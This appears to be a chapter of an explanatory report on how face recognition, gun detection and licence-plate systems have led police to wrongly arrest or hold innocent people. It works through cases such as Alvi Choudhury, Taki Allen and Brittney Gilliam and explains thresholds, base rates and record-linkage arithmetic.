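Britain has no legal standard for the accuracy of face recognition, so police forces handle accuracy differently, according to Biometric Update's *UK regulators pan patchwork policy for law enforcement facial recognition*. Brian Plastow, Scotland's biometrics commissioner, says in the article that police in England and Wales are "really just marking their own homework".

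In 2024, police leaders raised the threshold after NPL found that the national database's software returned more false matches for some groups. Both false positives and successful matches fell. The National Police Chiefs' Council told chief constables about the change in November 2024 and lowered the threshold the same month after forces complained, according to Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that forces had objected to getting fewer potential suspects.

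The forces' preference makes some sense for detectives, who can rule out a wrong candidate after a few enquiries, whereas a burglar who never appears on the list may stay free. But a detective notices an empty results page at once and may never meet the stranger harmed by a false match, so feedback from users will tend to lower the threshold.

Suppliers expect customers to lower the threshold when the stakes rise. Rob Watts, president of the face-recognition firm Corsight AI, said in Biometric Update's *Essex Police reveal impressive accuracy of LFR from Corsight, Digital Barriers* that a shopping mall wants alerts only for very certain matches, because its guards cannot deal with constant false alarms. Police hunting an armed murderer, he said, would want to look at any relevant footage, even if the match is less certain. That is sensible when people review the footage, but police might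 also send an armed robot after an armed murderer, and the lower threshold would then apply when a false match could kill.

Targets can also be loose. In November 2025 the Home Office tried live face recognition at the port of Holyhead in Wales, with a target false alert rate of 0.1%. Biometric Update's *No false alerts in UK PoC of live facial recognition* reports no false alerts among about 7,500 faces, though the target would have allowed seven or eight. Across the 1.38 million faces in Western Australia, a system that only just met that target would have produced about 1,400 false alerts.

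### Alvi Choudhury

In January 2026 two police officers arrested Alvi Choudhury, a 26-year-old software engineer, at his home in Southampton. Thames Valley Police wanted him for a £3,000 burglary in Milton Keynes, a town about 100 miles away that he says he had never visited. Software had matched security-camera footage of the burglar to his photograph in the Police National Database. He spent nearly ten hours in custody before officers came to question him, saw that he was not the man in the footage and let him go at about two in the morning.

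Choudhury had no criminal record. Police had his photograph on file only because they had wrongly arrested him once before, in 2021.

*How My Client Alvi Choudhury Was Wrongfully Arrested* lists warning signs that Gould believes officers ignored, including the distance and the age of the photograph, which police had taken more than four years before the burglary. Gould is Choudhury's solicitor and is suing the police for him. Choudhury told the Guardian that the burglar looked about ten years younger, with lighter skin, a bigger nose and no beard, according to Eastern Eye's *UK police wrongly arrest Asian man in Southampton after facial recognition error*.

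Thames Valley Police defended the arrest by saying that officers had compared the images themselves. Yet according to Prospect's *The rise of facial recognition policing*, the force also wrote to Choudhury that the arrest "may have been the result of bias within facial recognition technology". Gould points to the NPL rates for Asian men and for people in their twenties, and Choudhury belongs to both groups. Such a mistake is more likely at those rates, but they can't show that bias caused this one, because a search can also return a White man who looks enough like the suspect.

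Officers accepted the match after comparing two photographs. The officers who later met Choudhury rejected it, but by then he was in a cell. The detention was harmful, but he could still go home. If a robot had used force based on the photographs, officers would have met him too late to prevent it.

### What the inspectors found

In November 2026 the police inspectorate for England and Wales, HMICFRS, published a review of how forces search photographs after a crime. The inspectors found that experienced investigators generally knew they had to back up a match with other evidence, but some junior ones did not. LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns* quotes them as saying that some investigators did not know results were "intelligence rather than evidence". In a few cases, officers relied too heavily on the software and acted wrongly.

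A Home Office survey published at the same time supports this. About a third of the 779 database users who answered did not know that a face match does not count as legal evidence of identity. Nearly two-thirds could not recall any training on face recognition in the past year. Only 13% of eligible users took part, so the shares among all eligible users could be quite different.

Forces must audit 1% of the searches, but 22 forces sent in either no return or an incomplete one, and seven had not appointed an auditor. The inspectors also found that the searchable database held custody photographs that forces should have deleted. The people in those photographs can still come up as suspects in a search.

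The inspectors could not establish whether the software's bias had contributed to any wrongful arrest, but the records were so poor that this is weak evidence that it had not. Big Brother Watch, a campaign group, objects that police still use the software at settings they know to be biased. The Home Office has chosen a different algorithm, from the firm Idemia, for a planned national system.

### The police case

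Police answer that the technology finds people they would otherwise miss. Eurasia Review's *A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant* cites Home Office figures linking live face recognition to 962 arrests by the Metropolitan Police in the year to September 2025. In Western Australia, the cameras picked out a 78-year-old man who had failed to appear in court in a child sex offences case and a woman whose arrest warrant had been outstanding for 426 days.

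Searches after a crime also save time. Kathryn Stone, one of the inspectors, says in HMICFRS's *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight* that officers get results in seconds and no longer have to compare images by hand. Forces also don't have to publish as many pictures of suspects in public appeals, and they can use the searches to identify missing or dead people.

These benefits are real, but nobody has measured them well. Not everyone who is arrested is convicted, and police might have caught some of the 962 anyway. The inspectors found that forces generally could not show that face searches had improved their performance, even though they run more than 300,000 searches a year.

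Police forces that have published figures for live face recognition claim high accuracy. Essex Police had one false alert among 61 in its first 38 deployments. The force later paused its live face recognition because of accuracy and bias risks, according to *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) from the ICO, Britain's data-protection regulator. The Metropolitan Police reported one false alert from almost half a million faces in Croydon, south London, but Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly* notes that the force had not released the full evaluation, so outsiders could not check the figure.

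Even a small number of false alerts can fall disproportionately on one group. Big Brother Watch's *The Met Police’s use of live facial recognition branded “chilling” by campaigners* (2025) reports that 80% of the people the force's cameras wrongly flagged in a year were Black. If the Croydon rate held across London, that year's three million scans would have produced only about six false alerts, so the percentage probably describes a handful of people. It is consistent with the pattern in the NPL tests, but six cases would be too few to establish that pattern on their own.

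### What a moving camera sees

Face recognition works best with good pictures. In the NPL volunteers' pictures, there were about 200 pixels between the eyes, and the photographers discarded blurred shots. Eurasia Review notes that accuracy varies with the algorithm, the conditions and the group of people in the continuing tests of searches against large galleries run by the United States' National Institute of Standards and Technology. The Australian force says that accuracy was high and differed little between groups in tests "in controlled environments", which would not include a street at night.

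Distance is the simplest problem. Human eyes are about 6.3 centimetres apart, so a camera with a 90-degree view and an image 3,840 pixels wide puts about 24 pixels between the eyes of a person five metres away. The person would have to stand 60 centimetres from the lens for that number to reach 200. A zoom lens enlarges the face but narrows the view, and a patrol robot needs a wide view to avoid running into people.

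Movement blurs the image. Someone walking across the view at 1.5 metres per second moves three centimetres during an exposure of a fiftieth of a second, which is nearly half the distance between the eyes. An exposure ten times shorter would cut the blur to three millimetres but let in a tenth of the light, so after dark, pictures of faces are either blurred or dim and grainy. A van crew can park where people walk towards the camera in good light, but a robot on patrol films people from the side, at a distance and under street lamps, and its turning adds more blur.

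Blur, darkness and a turned head mostly lower the similarity score between two pictures of the same person, so the system misses more true matches. Lowering the threshold to recover those matches is dangerous because more strangers also pass, and a blurred face may already resemble many strangers.

Even in the NPL test, 28 searches gave such odd results that the researchers checked them by hand and could mark the eye positions manually. In some, the software had matched a small face in the background instead of the intended one. Crowds contain many background faces, and a robot acting alone would have nobody to mark the right face.

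Ageing also lowers scores, because the person changes while the stored photograph stays the same. Choudhury's photograph was more than four years old. The NPL volunteers had all their pictures taken in one collection in 2022, so the test hardly measured the effect of ageing.

Identical twins cause the reverse error. The volunteers included one pair, and the software never returned one twin in place of the other. But their pictures scored as high against each other as two pictures of the same person usually do. If only the wanted twin is on a watchlist and the other walks past, the list has no picture of the second twin to score higher, and no workable threshold would reliably prevent a false match.

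### Deliberate deception

All these errors happen without anyone trying to cause them. A person can also avoid recognition deliberately by covering or altering his face to bring his score below the threshold. Making the software take one face for another requires pushing a score above it.

Researchers have also generated synthetic faces, sometimes called master faces, that match many different people. The templates of some real faces are close together, so a synthetic face whose template lies among them can score above the threshold against many people. At a locked door, such an image might let an intruder in. On a robot's watchlist it could do more harm, because many innocent passers-by would match a wanted person who does not exist. Police would need to control who can add photographs to the list and trace each one to a real person. Raising the threshold makes impersonation harder but evasion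 easier.

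## A snack bag taken for a gun: the Baltimore County alert of 2025

A robot could also misjudge what a person is holding. On the evening of 20 October 2025, software watching the cameras at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, mistook a teenager's bag of Doritos for a gun. School and police officials cancelled the alert within about two minutes. Police still arrived 17 minutes after the cancellation and handcuffed 16-year-old Taki Allen at gunpoint.

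The software belongs to Omnilert, a Virginia company, and runs on cameras that schools already have. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) describes the official procedure, in which safety staff review each alert, validate or cancel it, and call the police only if they validate it. Principals and other staff also receive alerts, but only "for awareness".

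### From 7:04 to 7:23

Most of the times below come from that statement, which the school system and the police issued jointly. The dispatch time and the boys' wait come from the lawsuit that Allen and three friends filed in November 2026, as reported in IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun, Sending Armed Police*. No court has ruled on the lawsuit's claims.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| About 6:30 p.m. | Allen and three friends wait outside for a ride home from football practice |
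| 7:04 | Omnilert sends the alert |
| 7:05 to 7:06 | Two school safety officials and a police liaison officer review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 | The principal reports the alert to the school's own police officer, who calls the local precinct |
| 7:21 | The police send officers to the school |
| 7:23 | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

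At least six police cars converged on the school. According to the complaint, officers ordered the four boys to their knees, handcuffed them and searched them all. CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system*, which draws on body-camera footage, reports that they searched only one. The officers found no gun.

According to the complaint, one officer told the boys, "Hey, thanks for not running away, that would have been a real problem." A frightened teenager might well run from drawn guns, and officers who already believed he was armed could have taken that as confirmation.

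### How software finds a gun in a picture

An object detector works on single frames of video. A neural network scans the frame and proposes thousands of candidate boxes, rectangles of different sizes that might contain something. It gives each box a score for every class of object it has learned, such as "pistol", "rifle" or "person". The raw output for a class, *z*, can be any number, so the software usually converts it to a value between 0 and 1:

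score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

A raw output of 2.2 becomes a score of 0.90. The software discards every box that scores below the threshold. Several of the remaining boxes usually surround the same object, so the software keeps the highest-scoring one and removes any that overlap it heavily. It measures overlap by dividing the area two boxes share by the total area they cover.

Many systems then wait until the object appears in several frames. If the software mistakenly detected a gun in one frame in a thousand, and its errors were independent, the chance of three errors in a row would be one in a billion. Waiting removes brief errors, such as a reflection from a passing car. It helps much less when a boy holds a bag at the same angle for three seconds, because the frames are almost identical.

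The Kenwood alert had a 90% confidence rating, according to the complaint. Like the 93% in Robert Dillon's case, this figure doesn't give the chance that the system was right. Engineers can calibrate a detector on test footage so that nine in ten detections scoring 0.90 are guns, but the calibration fails in a school, where guns are far rarer than in the footage.

### A few pixels of foil

Maryland's Inspector General for Education concluded that the chip bag itself had not set off the alert. According to the report, as quoted in the Baltimore Banner, the software reacted to the "hand movement, including its position and angle". Allen was holding something that stuck out slightly beyond his fingers, at an angle, near his hip or pocket. Omnilert's spokesman, Blake Mitchell, blamed the lighting, the colours on the bag and the way Allen held it. The two explanations are compatible, because a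 detector scores everything inside the bounding box, including the hand, the object and the light on both.

Omnilert has declined to release the picture, citing its privacy policy. Mitchell told The Baltimore Banner that to most people it still looks like a gun, even when they know it isn't one. Police showed the picture to Allen, who said it looked like a bag of chips.

A distant camera records little detail of a small object. At a distance of 15 metres, a camera with a 90-degree view covers a width of 30 metres. If its image is 1,920 pixels wide, that is 64 pixels per metre, so a 20-centimetre pistol is about 13 pixels long. If a hand covers all but five centimetres of the pistol, only about three pixels of its length are visible.

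A phone is about as long as a small pistol, and people grip it in a similar way. A clarinet is a dark tube, like a rifle barrel. Close up, the phone's screen or the clarinet's keys would distinguish it from a gun, but fingers, sleeves and distance hide those details. The software then has to rely on what surrounds the object, such as a bent arm and a closed fist at the hip.

Training rarely prepares a detector for such objects. Developers need thousands of labelled pictures of guns, but guns seldom appear on school cameras, so they have to stage many of these pictures or get them elsewhere. Pictures without guns are easy to collect, but most show nothing that looks like a gun. A crumpled foil bag held low under a lamp after sunset may not appear in them. Developers can run the detector on ordinary footage, collect its false alarms and retrain it with the correct labels. This helps with objects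 that have already fooled the detector, but pupils keep bringing new ones.

### Three false alarms a day

Even a very low error rate per frame produces frequent false alarms. Suppose a school has 100 cameras and the software checks one frame from each every second for eight hours a day, or 2.88 million frames. At one false alarm per million frames, staff would get about three false alarms a day, or more than 500 in a 180-day school year.

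Baltimore County has far more cameras, over 7,000 by the school system's count and 9,500 by the inspector general's. Staff have received thousands of alerts since 2023, and fewer than 1% required a call to the police, according to the inspector general. Lon Engel, a lawyer for the four students, says in WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police* that the county has 12 false positives a day. If the software checks 7,000 cameras once a second around the clock, that is about one false alert per 50 million frames. Almost all of a detector's alerts can therefore be false even if it misclassifies very few frames.

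The New Republic's *Cops Detained Teens at Gunpoint After AI Misidentified Bag of Chips* describes 99% of the county's alerts as false positives. That probably overstates the finding slightly, because an alert for a realistic toy gun may be a reasonable detection even if it doesn't need the police. The article also quotes Omnilert's claim that its software "distinguishes guns from inert objects such as cell phones, hand tools, common office objects". It may do so most of the time, but it checks so many frames that even rare errors produce many false alerts.

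Omnilert told WMAR-2 News that its system forwards anything that could be a firearm to trained people "because missing a real gun is the worst possible outcome". Myriam Rogers, the superintendent at the time, similarly said in CBS News' *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school* that the program had done its job by prompting people to look.

That justifies a low threshold if a false alarm takes up two minutes of a safety officer's time, but not if it sends armed police. Lungo and Johnson, in *How AI can lead to false arrests and wrongful convictions*, compare the choice with screening for an infectious disease, where a test may be deliberately set to allow many false positives because professionals then examine the patients. In policing, they point out, suppliers or police agencies often set the threshold out of public view.

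### Was the software biased?

Allen and his friends are Black, and his grandfather, Lamont Davis, suspects that race played a part in the alert. The inspector general found no bias, reasoning that the software does not use race or gender and analyzes only a moving object. But software that receives no information about race can still make more errors for some groups than for others. Police face-recognition software tested by Britain's National Physical Laboratory returned more false matches for Black and Asian volunteers without needing data on anyone's race. To find out whether a weapon detector has a similar fault, investigators would have to compare how often it flags unarmed people from different groups in similar conditions.

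Davis also asks whether the principal would have called for help if the boys had been white. Testing the software could not answer that.

### A second look

Before the alert reached the schools, Omnilert's monitoring team looked at the image, decided that it closely resembled a gun and passed it on. The county's reviewers then recognised a snack bag, according to the complaint. They had also received a short video, which may explain the difference, since a few seconds of someone eating can rule out a gun when a single frame cannot.

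Software could also make the second check. A vision-language model, which answers written questions about pictures, could check the alert image and identify what the boy was holding. It can use more of the scene, such as friends chatting on a bench, than a detector trained only to find guns. But if it receives the same blurred frame, it will lack the same detail and may still name an object confidently.

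Suppose, using invented figures, that such a model rejected 90% of false alerts and wrongly rejected 5% of real guns. Twelve false alerts a day would fall to about one, but the system would also miss one in every 20 guns that the detector had found. Whether that is an improvement depends on who acts on the alerts. A school would need to measure the real rates on its own cameras, since a model that does well on clear photographs may do badly on a distant hand at night.

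Alert counts don't include guns that the software missed. In January 2025 a 17-year-old fatally shot a fellow student and then himself at Antioch High School in Nashville, which also used Omnilert. An injured student is suing the company, claiming that its system failed to detect the handgun before the shooting, as NewsChannel 5's *Tennessee student injured in Antioch High School shooting sues gun detection company* reports. CBS News describes the gun as hidden, and camera software can't recognise a gun that isn't visible on camera.

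A proper test would measure both missed guns and false alarms, because a supplier that publishes only its detection rate could have achieved it by raising an alarm at nearly everything. Testers could send volunteers past the cameras with guns, replicas, phones, umbrellas and instruments, by day and by night, at known distances, without letting the supplier train its system on the footage first.

### Other schools

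On 7 November 2025, less than three weeks after the Kenwood incident, an Omnilert alert brought police to Parkville High School, in the same county. Staff moved students while officers searched and found no weapon, according to Hoodline's *False Alarm at Parkville High School Questions AI Security* (2025), an AI-assisted local news report. The county had held a safety update for staff two days earlier. Retraining can teach people how to handle an alert, but it doesn't make the detector better at recognising guns.

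Charles County, also in Maryland, sends its Omnilert alerts only to its security team. Jason Stoddard, who runs the team, told The Baltimore Banner that the district had had no false positives. But he also described asking principals to identify pupils the system had flagged, and contacting the parents of those who had been playing with toy weapons. He evidently doesn't count those alerts as false, so the two counties' false-positive records aren't directly comparable. His account does suggest that a small group of reviewers can deal with a flagged toy without an armed response.

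The Baltimore County error gives reason to doubt Thai officials who say their police robot can tell water guns from real ones. That task is harder than recognising a snack bag, because toymakers copy the shape of a gun and people grip and aim the toy in the same way. The software would have to rely on clues such as bright plastic or a water tank, so it could mistake a black water pistol for a real weapon, and someone could disguise a real pistol with paint. If 20,000 people carried water guns and the software judged 99.9% of them correctly, it would still mistake 20 of them for gunmen.

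### Why the cancellation did not stop the police

Fifteen people received the Kenwood alert, five from the school system and ten from the police. They received the cancellation in a separate notice. The principal, Kate Smith, opened the alert in a text message, followed the link to the video and paused it to enlarge the picture. The inspector general found that zooming in on a phone could cause someone to overlook the cancellation text. Smith told investigators that she noticed the cancellation only after hearing that police had cleared the grounds.

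Engel says instead that the principal "overrode" the cancellation, which would mean she knew the safety staff had ruled out a gun, but according to the inspector general she didn't know this. Either way, a principal who was supposed to receive alerts only for information could still set off an armed response to a cancelled alert.

According to the complaint, Smith sent the school's police officer a screenshot, which would not update if the alert was cancelled. *US students sue over AI weapon alert triggered by chips*, a UA.News summary of an Ars Technica article, reports that she wrote in her message that the object "might not" be a weapon. By the time the first patrol car arrived, the police were responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon. The doubt had disappeared as the message passed from person to person, which is the danger Lungo and Johnson describe when a statistical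 estimate becomes a decision to send officers.

The police also had chances to stop the response. One of the three people who cancelled the alert was a police sergeant. The complaint also alleges that the responding officers had the picture of Allen but did not look at it before drawing their guns. Baltimore County Police said that officers "responded appropriately and proportionally based on the information provided at the time". That may excuse the responding officers, but it doesn't explain why the department gave them worse information than it had.

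Omnilert now says "a canceled alert must stay canceled". The county's reviewers had corrected the mistake in time, as the company says, but its product let the picture of the supposed gun stay open on a phone without making the cancellation impossible to miss. The inspector general recommended reviewing how many people receive alerts, training staff twice a year, and using Omnilert's app instead of text messages so that everyone sees an alert in the same format. The students want a court to bar the county from using the system until it has adequate procedures for checking alerts and passing on cancellations, according to Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Omnilert*.

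Those measures would help, but they still rely on people reading their messages. A safer design would stamp "cancelled" across the image and make dispatchers check an alert's current status before sending anyone. That check matters most once the alert leaves the school system. WMAR-2 News' *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* reports that the inspector general warned that the schools lose control over alert notifications when police become involved.

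A robot would need the same check immediately before using force, or it could act on a stored alert that people had already withdrawn. It would also have to wait long enough for people to withdraw a false alert. Campus Guardian Angel, which runs the school drones in Florida, aims to incapacitate an attacker within 60 seconds of launch. OECD's *AI-Powered Emergency Response Drones Deployed at Deltona High School*, an AI-generated entry, says those drones use AI gun detection, although pilots steer them. At Kenwood, three people working quickly took up to two minutes to cancel the alert, so a machine that met the company's target could have hit Allen before they finished.

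## A licence plate matched to the wrong vehicle: the Aurora stop of 2020

Police can stop an innocent driver even when software reads the licence plate correctly, if a database links the number to the wrong record. On the morning of 2 August 2020, Brittney Gilliam was sitting in a parked SUV in Aurora, Colorado, looking on her phone for an open nail salon. Her six-year-old daughter, her sister and two nieces were with her. Two police officers pulled up behind them with guns drawn, ordered everyone out and made them lie face down. A plate check had wrongly matched the SUV to a stolen motorcycle from Montana.

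### From the alert to the handcuffs

An automatic plate reader is a camera whose software reads the plates of passing vehicles and checks them against a list of wanted vehicles. One at an Aurora junction flagged the SUV, a blue 2009 Dodge Journey with Colorado plates. Officer Darian Dasko recognised the alert because he had seen it several times in July, according to Aurora Police Department's *General Offense Hardcopy* (2021). His partner, Madisen Moen, had graduated from the police academy two days earlier.

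The officers asked the dispatcher whether the plate or the vehicle was stolen. The dispatcher answered "the vehicle", which was true of the motorcycle but not of the car. Aurora trained its officers to respond to a suspected stolen car with a "high-risk stop", in which they drew their guns and ordered everybody to lie on the ground.

Gilliam told Dasko that the car was her sister's and that it had been stolen "a long time ago". It had been stolen, but police had recovered it in February, three days after the theft. Reason's *The Cops Who Drew Guns and Forced an Innocent Family To Lie* reports that she offered to show the registration and that Dasko kept saying the car was stolen. The old theft had nothing to do with the alert but made it easier to believe. A lieutenant at the scene guessed that someone had forgotten to delete the February report.

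Another officer, Michael Enriquez, found the real cause on his way there. He ran the plate and got both the Dodge's registration and a stolen-vehicle record with the same number. The record was for a yellow 2000 Honda motorcycle with Montana plates. He radioed this to the dispatcher and the officers at the scene.

Dasko wrote that officers took off the handcuffs once he knew about the motorcycle. But Denver7's *No charges for Aurora officers who handcuffed Black family* reports that, according to the prosecutors' review, the dispatcher passed on the correction before Dasko put Gilliam in his patrol car and before Moen handcuffed two of the girls. Officers had their guns out for about three and a half minutes and removed the girls' handcuffs after about eight and a half, according to *Family of Black girls handcuffed, held at gunpoint by Colorado police* (Slevin, 2024).

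In January 2021 prosecutors called the stop "unacceptable and preventable" but brought no charges, partly because the officers had followed their training. The department suspended Dasko for 160 hours. The family's lawsuit blamed "profound and systematic" racism for the officers' conduct. In February 2024 their lawyer, David Lane, announced a $1.9 million settlement.

"You can't be robocop and be an effective cop," Lane said. A real robot would carry out the high-risk procedure every time, unless its designers had programmed exceptions. One of the Aurora officers drew his Taser, saw that the young person on the ground did not look like a threat, and put it away.

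### A car checked against its own photograph

The camera had read the number correctly, although several police reports call the alert a "misread". The SUV and the motorcycle had plates with the same number from different states. Dasko emailed the department's technical staff to ask them to remove the SUV from the system as a misread. That might spare Gilliam's family another stop, but it would not protect other drivers whose plate number matches that of a stolen vehicle from another state.

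Dasko visually checked the SUV, a blue Dodge, against the picture in the alert, which also showed a blue Dodge. But the plate reader had taken that picture as the SUV drove past, so he was comparing the car with a photograph of itself. He needed to compare it with a description of the stolen vehicle, and KPBS's *No Charges For Colorado Officers Who Held Black Children At Gunpoint* (2021) reports that the officers never made that comparison.

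Prosecutors concluded that Dasko "had no reasonable way to know" about the error when he began the stop. He had asked the dispatcher, which counts in his favour. Yet Enriquez found the mismatch with an ordinary search, and Reason argues that Dasko could have run the same search first. The car was parked, so a minute's delay would have done little harm.

The motorcycle's record was in good order. The Weld County sheriff's office had entered it in April and updated it ten days before the stop. NCIC's *License Plate File* (2026), a manual for the national crime database, treats motorcycle plates as a separate type from ordinary car plates, and the record identified the plate as a motorcycle's. The alert system did not use this information to rule out the SUV.

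### How record linkage weighs the evidence

Record linkage means deciding whether two records refer to the same person or object. The crudest method matches records on a single identical field, such as the plate number. In 1969 the statisticians Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter published a method that compares several fields and gives each one a weight.

The weight depends on two probabilities. The first, *m*, is the chance that a field agrees when both records refer to the same vehicle. It is less than 1 because cameras misread plates, clerks mistype and owners repaint their cars. The second, *u*, is the chance that the field agrees by coincidence when the records refer to different vehicles. The weights are

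agreement: log₂(*m* / *u*)

disagreement: log₂((1 − *m*) / (1 − *u*))

Adding one point to the total doubles the odds that the records belong together, and subtracting one halves them. The values below are invented.

| Field | *m* | *u* | Weight if it agrees | Weight if it disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plate number | 0.95 | 0.001 | +9.9 | −4.3 |
| Vehicle type | 0.99 | 0.5 | +1.0 | −5.6 |
| State of issue | 0.98 | 0.1 | +3.3 | −5.5 |
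| Colour | 0.90 | 0.15 | +2.6 | −3.1 |

A mismatch in vehicle type is strong evidence that two records describe different vehicles, because a car almost never turns out to be a motorcycle. Since half of all unrelated pairs have the same vehicle type, a match is only weak evidence that the records describe the same vehicle.

A system that joins records on the plate number alone would give the Aurora pair a score of +9.9. Including the other three fields lowers the total to −4.3. In the Fellegi–Sunter method, the software links pairs above an upper threshold, rejects those below a lower one and sends the rest to a person. With sensible thresholds, software that compared all four fields would not have linked Gilliam's car to the motorcycle.

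When the base rate of true matches is low, a pair needs a high total to be a likely match. Suppose that one in 10,000 of the pairs a system compares is a true match. If the system compares only plate numbers, a pair that agrees has about a 9% chance of being a true match. If all four fields agree, the chance is about 92%. For a pair like the one in Aurora, it is about one in 200,000.

Adding the weights assumes that the fields agree or disagree independently. Including the make as a fifth field would count much of the same evidence twice, because a Dodge is almost never a motorcycle.

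Police have a reason to take a plate match seriously even when the vehicle is wrong, because thieves put stolen plates on other cars. If officers are looking for the plate and not the vehicle, *m* for vehicle type might fall to 0.5, the same as *u*, and a disagreement would then have a weight of zero. So it mattered whether the plate or the vehicle was stolen. But a plate stolen from a Montana motorcycle would still be a Montana plate, and the registration showed that Gilliam's plate belonged on her Dodge.

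### Misread and incomplete plates

In some other stops, the camera did get the number wrong. On 11 February 2026, police in Sherwood, Arkansas, held a couple at gunpoint and handcuffed them while their six-week-old baby was in the back of the car. A camera from Flock Safety, which supplies plate readers to thousands of police agencies, had misread the plate, according to the Institute for Justice's *Dozens of Innocent Motorists Have Been Pulled Over* (2026). Carscoops (2026) adds that an officer on the scene noticed the error too late.

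Plate-reading software finds the plate in the picture and then identifies its characters. A bolt, dirt or glare can make it misread a character, for example an 8 as a B. If the software identifies each character correctly 99% of the time, it will misread about 7% of seven-character plates, or roughly 680 of every 10,000. Most of the wrong numbers match nothing on the list, but if one in 5,000 does, a camera that sees 10,000 cars a day will produce about one false alert a week.

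An officer can catch such an error by reading the plate himself, but this check does not help when the database is wrong. In June 2026 four police officers stopped Joel Feder, a motoring journalist, in a car park in Plymouth, Minnesota. His borrowed Range Rover had the manufacturer's plate 34 10 DTM, with the "10" in smaller characters. CBS News' *Flock cameras wrongly flag plates as stolen, lead to police stop* (2026) reports that when someone reported a plate stolen in California, the national database received it as 34 DTM.

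The missing digits made the record match more than one car. Another journalist, Tim Esterdahl, was driving a different Range Rover in Nebraska when police stopped him over the same faulty record. According to Blaze Media's *Welcome to the new traffic stop, where it's your word against AI's* (2026), Esterdahl wrote that the entry appeared to cover several plates with the same beginning and ending, though only one had gone missing. Esterdahl's car had never been sold, so its identification number was not in the database the officer used, and it took about 90 minutes to clear up the mistake.

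The two stops show how copying spreads an error. Once a national database passes a record to other systems, police far away can act on it without seeing the original report. Correcting the original does not necessarily correct the copies. An officer who finds a number in two databases may also think the second entry confirms the first, when both came from one typing mistake. The same error can also affect scores that rank people by their records.

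### Old records and shared names

An accurate record becomes dangerous if nobody deletes it in time. In August 2026, police in Wisconsin stopped Amber Newell at gunpoint twice in one week because an alert linked her car to a homicide in Milwaukee. Fstoppers' *A Flock Camera Flagged Her Car in a Homicide by Mistake* reports that, according to Milwaukee police, a staff member should have deleted the alert days earlier. It was still active after the first stop, so police stopped her again.

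Police databases can also list warrants that courts have withdrawn. *Herring v. United States*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 2009, concerned an Alabama man whom officers arrested on a warrant that a court had recalled five months earlier but a neighbouring county's computer still listed as active. A clerk discovered the mistake within about 15 minutes, but by then the officers had arrested and searched him.

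Names and birth dates identify people less precisely than they seem to. If 1,000 people share a name and were born over 60 years, about 23 pairs of them will also share a full birth date. In a 2017 Guardian article, the writer Lisa Selin Davis described how New York authorities had for years confused her with another Lisa S. Davis, who had the same birth date and a string of traffic tickets. In Fellegi and Sunter's terms, *u*, the probability that two different people's records agree, is higher for a common name than for a rare one, so agreement on "Smith" should carry less weight than agreement on an unusual surname.

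An audit found that Los Angeles police investigated 161 people in two months, more than two a day, over cars that their plate-reader system had wrongly flagged as stolen, according to 404 Media's *LAPD Regularly Pulled Over Innocent People*. Calculating an error rate would also require the number of correct alerts. Elsewhere, the known cases come mostly from reporters and lawyers. CBS News' *When license plate readers get it wrong* verified more than a dozen wrongful stops and cases of misuse in a six-month investigation.

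### The right car near the wrong crime

Even a correct link between a plate and its owner can lead to a false accusation. After a doorbell camera filmed a woman taking a parcel, police searched Flock's records for cars in the area, found Chrisanna Elser's and accused her of the theft. Blaze Media reports that Elser had driven through on her way to her tailor, more than a quarter of a mile from the house, and that her car's cameras showed she had not stopped. The authorities eventually voided her summons.

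Place and time are fields like any other, and *u* is high on a busy road because many unrelated cars pass. A camera record of a car near a crime is therefore weak evidence unless something else connects the driver to the crime. The absence of a record can also count in someone's favour, as it should have when a search for Robert Dillon's plate found no record.

### The right face and the wrong man

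In May 2025 deputies in Jacksonville, Florida, arrested a supermarket's assistant manager at work and accused him of trying to lure a 13-year-old girl online. The girl was actually an undercover officer. Someone on a dating app had sent the officer two photographs of a dark-haired man, and police searched for the face. According to The Florida Trib's *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom*, the search led them to the assistant manager, whom the newspaper calls Nick. He was the man in the photographs, but he had not sent them. Biometric Update reports that another man had taken them from Nick's Facebook page.

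This search matched the face to the right name, unlike the searches that led to Dillon and Angela Lipps. Police wrongly assumed that the sender had used his own picture. Suppose they were 99% sure that the face was Nick's, but there was only a 50% chance that the sender was the man in the photograph. The chance that Nick had sent the messages would then be 49.5%, and a perfect face search would raise it only to 50%.

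Investigators could have tested the assumption against other evidence. The photographs did not match the account's profile picture. The Florida Trib found no sign that investigators had asked for the account's details or telephone records before the arrest. It identified the sender as a man who had already pleaded guilty to a similar offence. The sheriff's office did not answer the newspaper's questions. After an earlier wrongful arrest, Sheriff T.K. Waters had said he would "probably kick" out of his office any officer who offered a face match as grounds for arrest.

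Nick spent a night in jail, and a court ordered him to live apart from his children, the younger of whom was seven months old. The case cost him $45,000 in lost wages and legal fees. Prosecutors dropped the charges and a judge ordered officials to erase the record, but the county clerk left it in a public database for more than a year and removed it only after the newspaper asked. Anyone who copied the database during that time could have copied the accusation too.

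What went wrong is less clear in the case of Jalil Richardson, of Charlotte, North Carolina. Jacksonville deputies arrested him in June 2026 over a stolen car. A deputy had used face recognition to compare surveillance footage with a fake Georgia identity card that someone had used to sell the car, and got a result of "85 percent" for Richardson. Biometric Update could not establish whether the card carried his photograph. Richardson says that before police sought a warrant, nobody contacted him or checked whether he had been in Florida. He lost his job and custody of his children, according to the publication.

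If the card carried his photograph, the software may have recognised him correctly, as it had recognised Nick, and police should have asked how his picture got there. Better face recognition would not protect someone whose picture a criminal has used. If the card did not carry his photograph, the software confused two faces, and a better algorithm or a clearer image might have prevented the arrest.

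## Scoring people from merged data: SKYNET and Lavender

A wrong database match attaches a false fact to someone, but software that merges many records can do harm even when every fact is true, by rating a harmless person as similar to a dangerous one. Nobody has documented a police robot that acts on such a rating, and the nearest examples come from intelligence and war. SKYNET was a US National Security Agency (NSA) programme that searched Pakistani phone records for al-Qaeda couriers. Lavender is an Israeli military system that, according to intelligence officers, marked tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspected militants.

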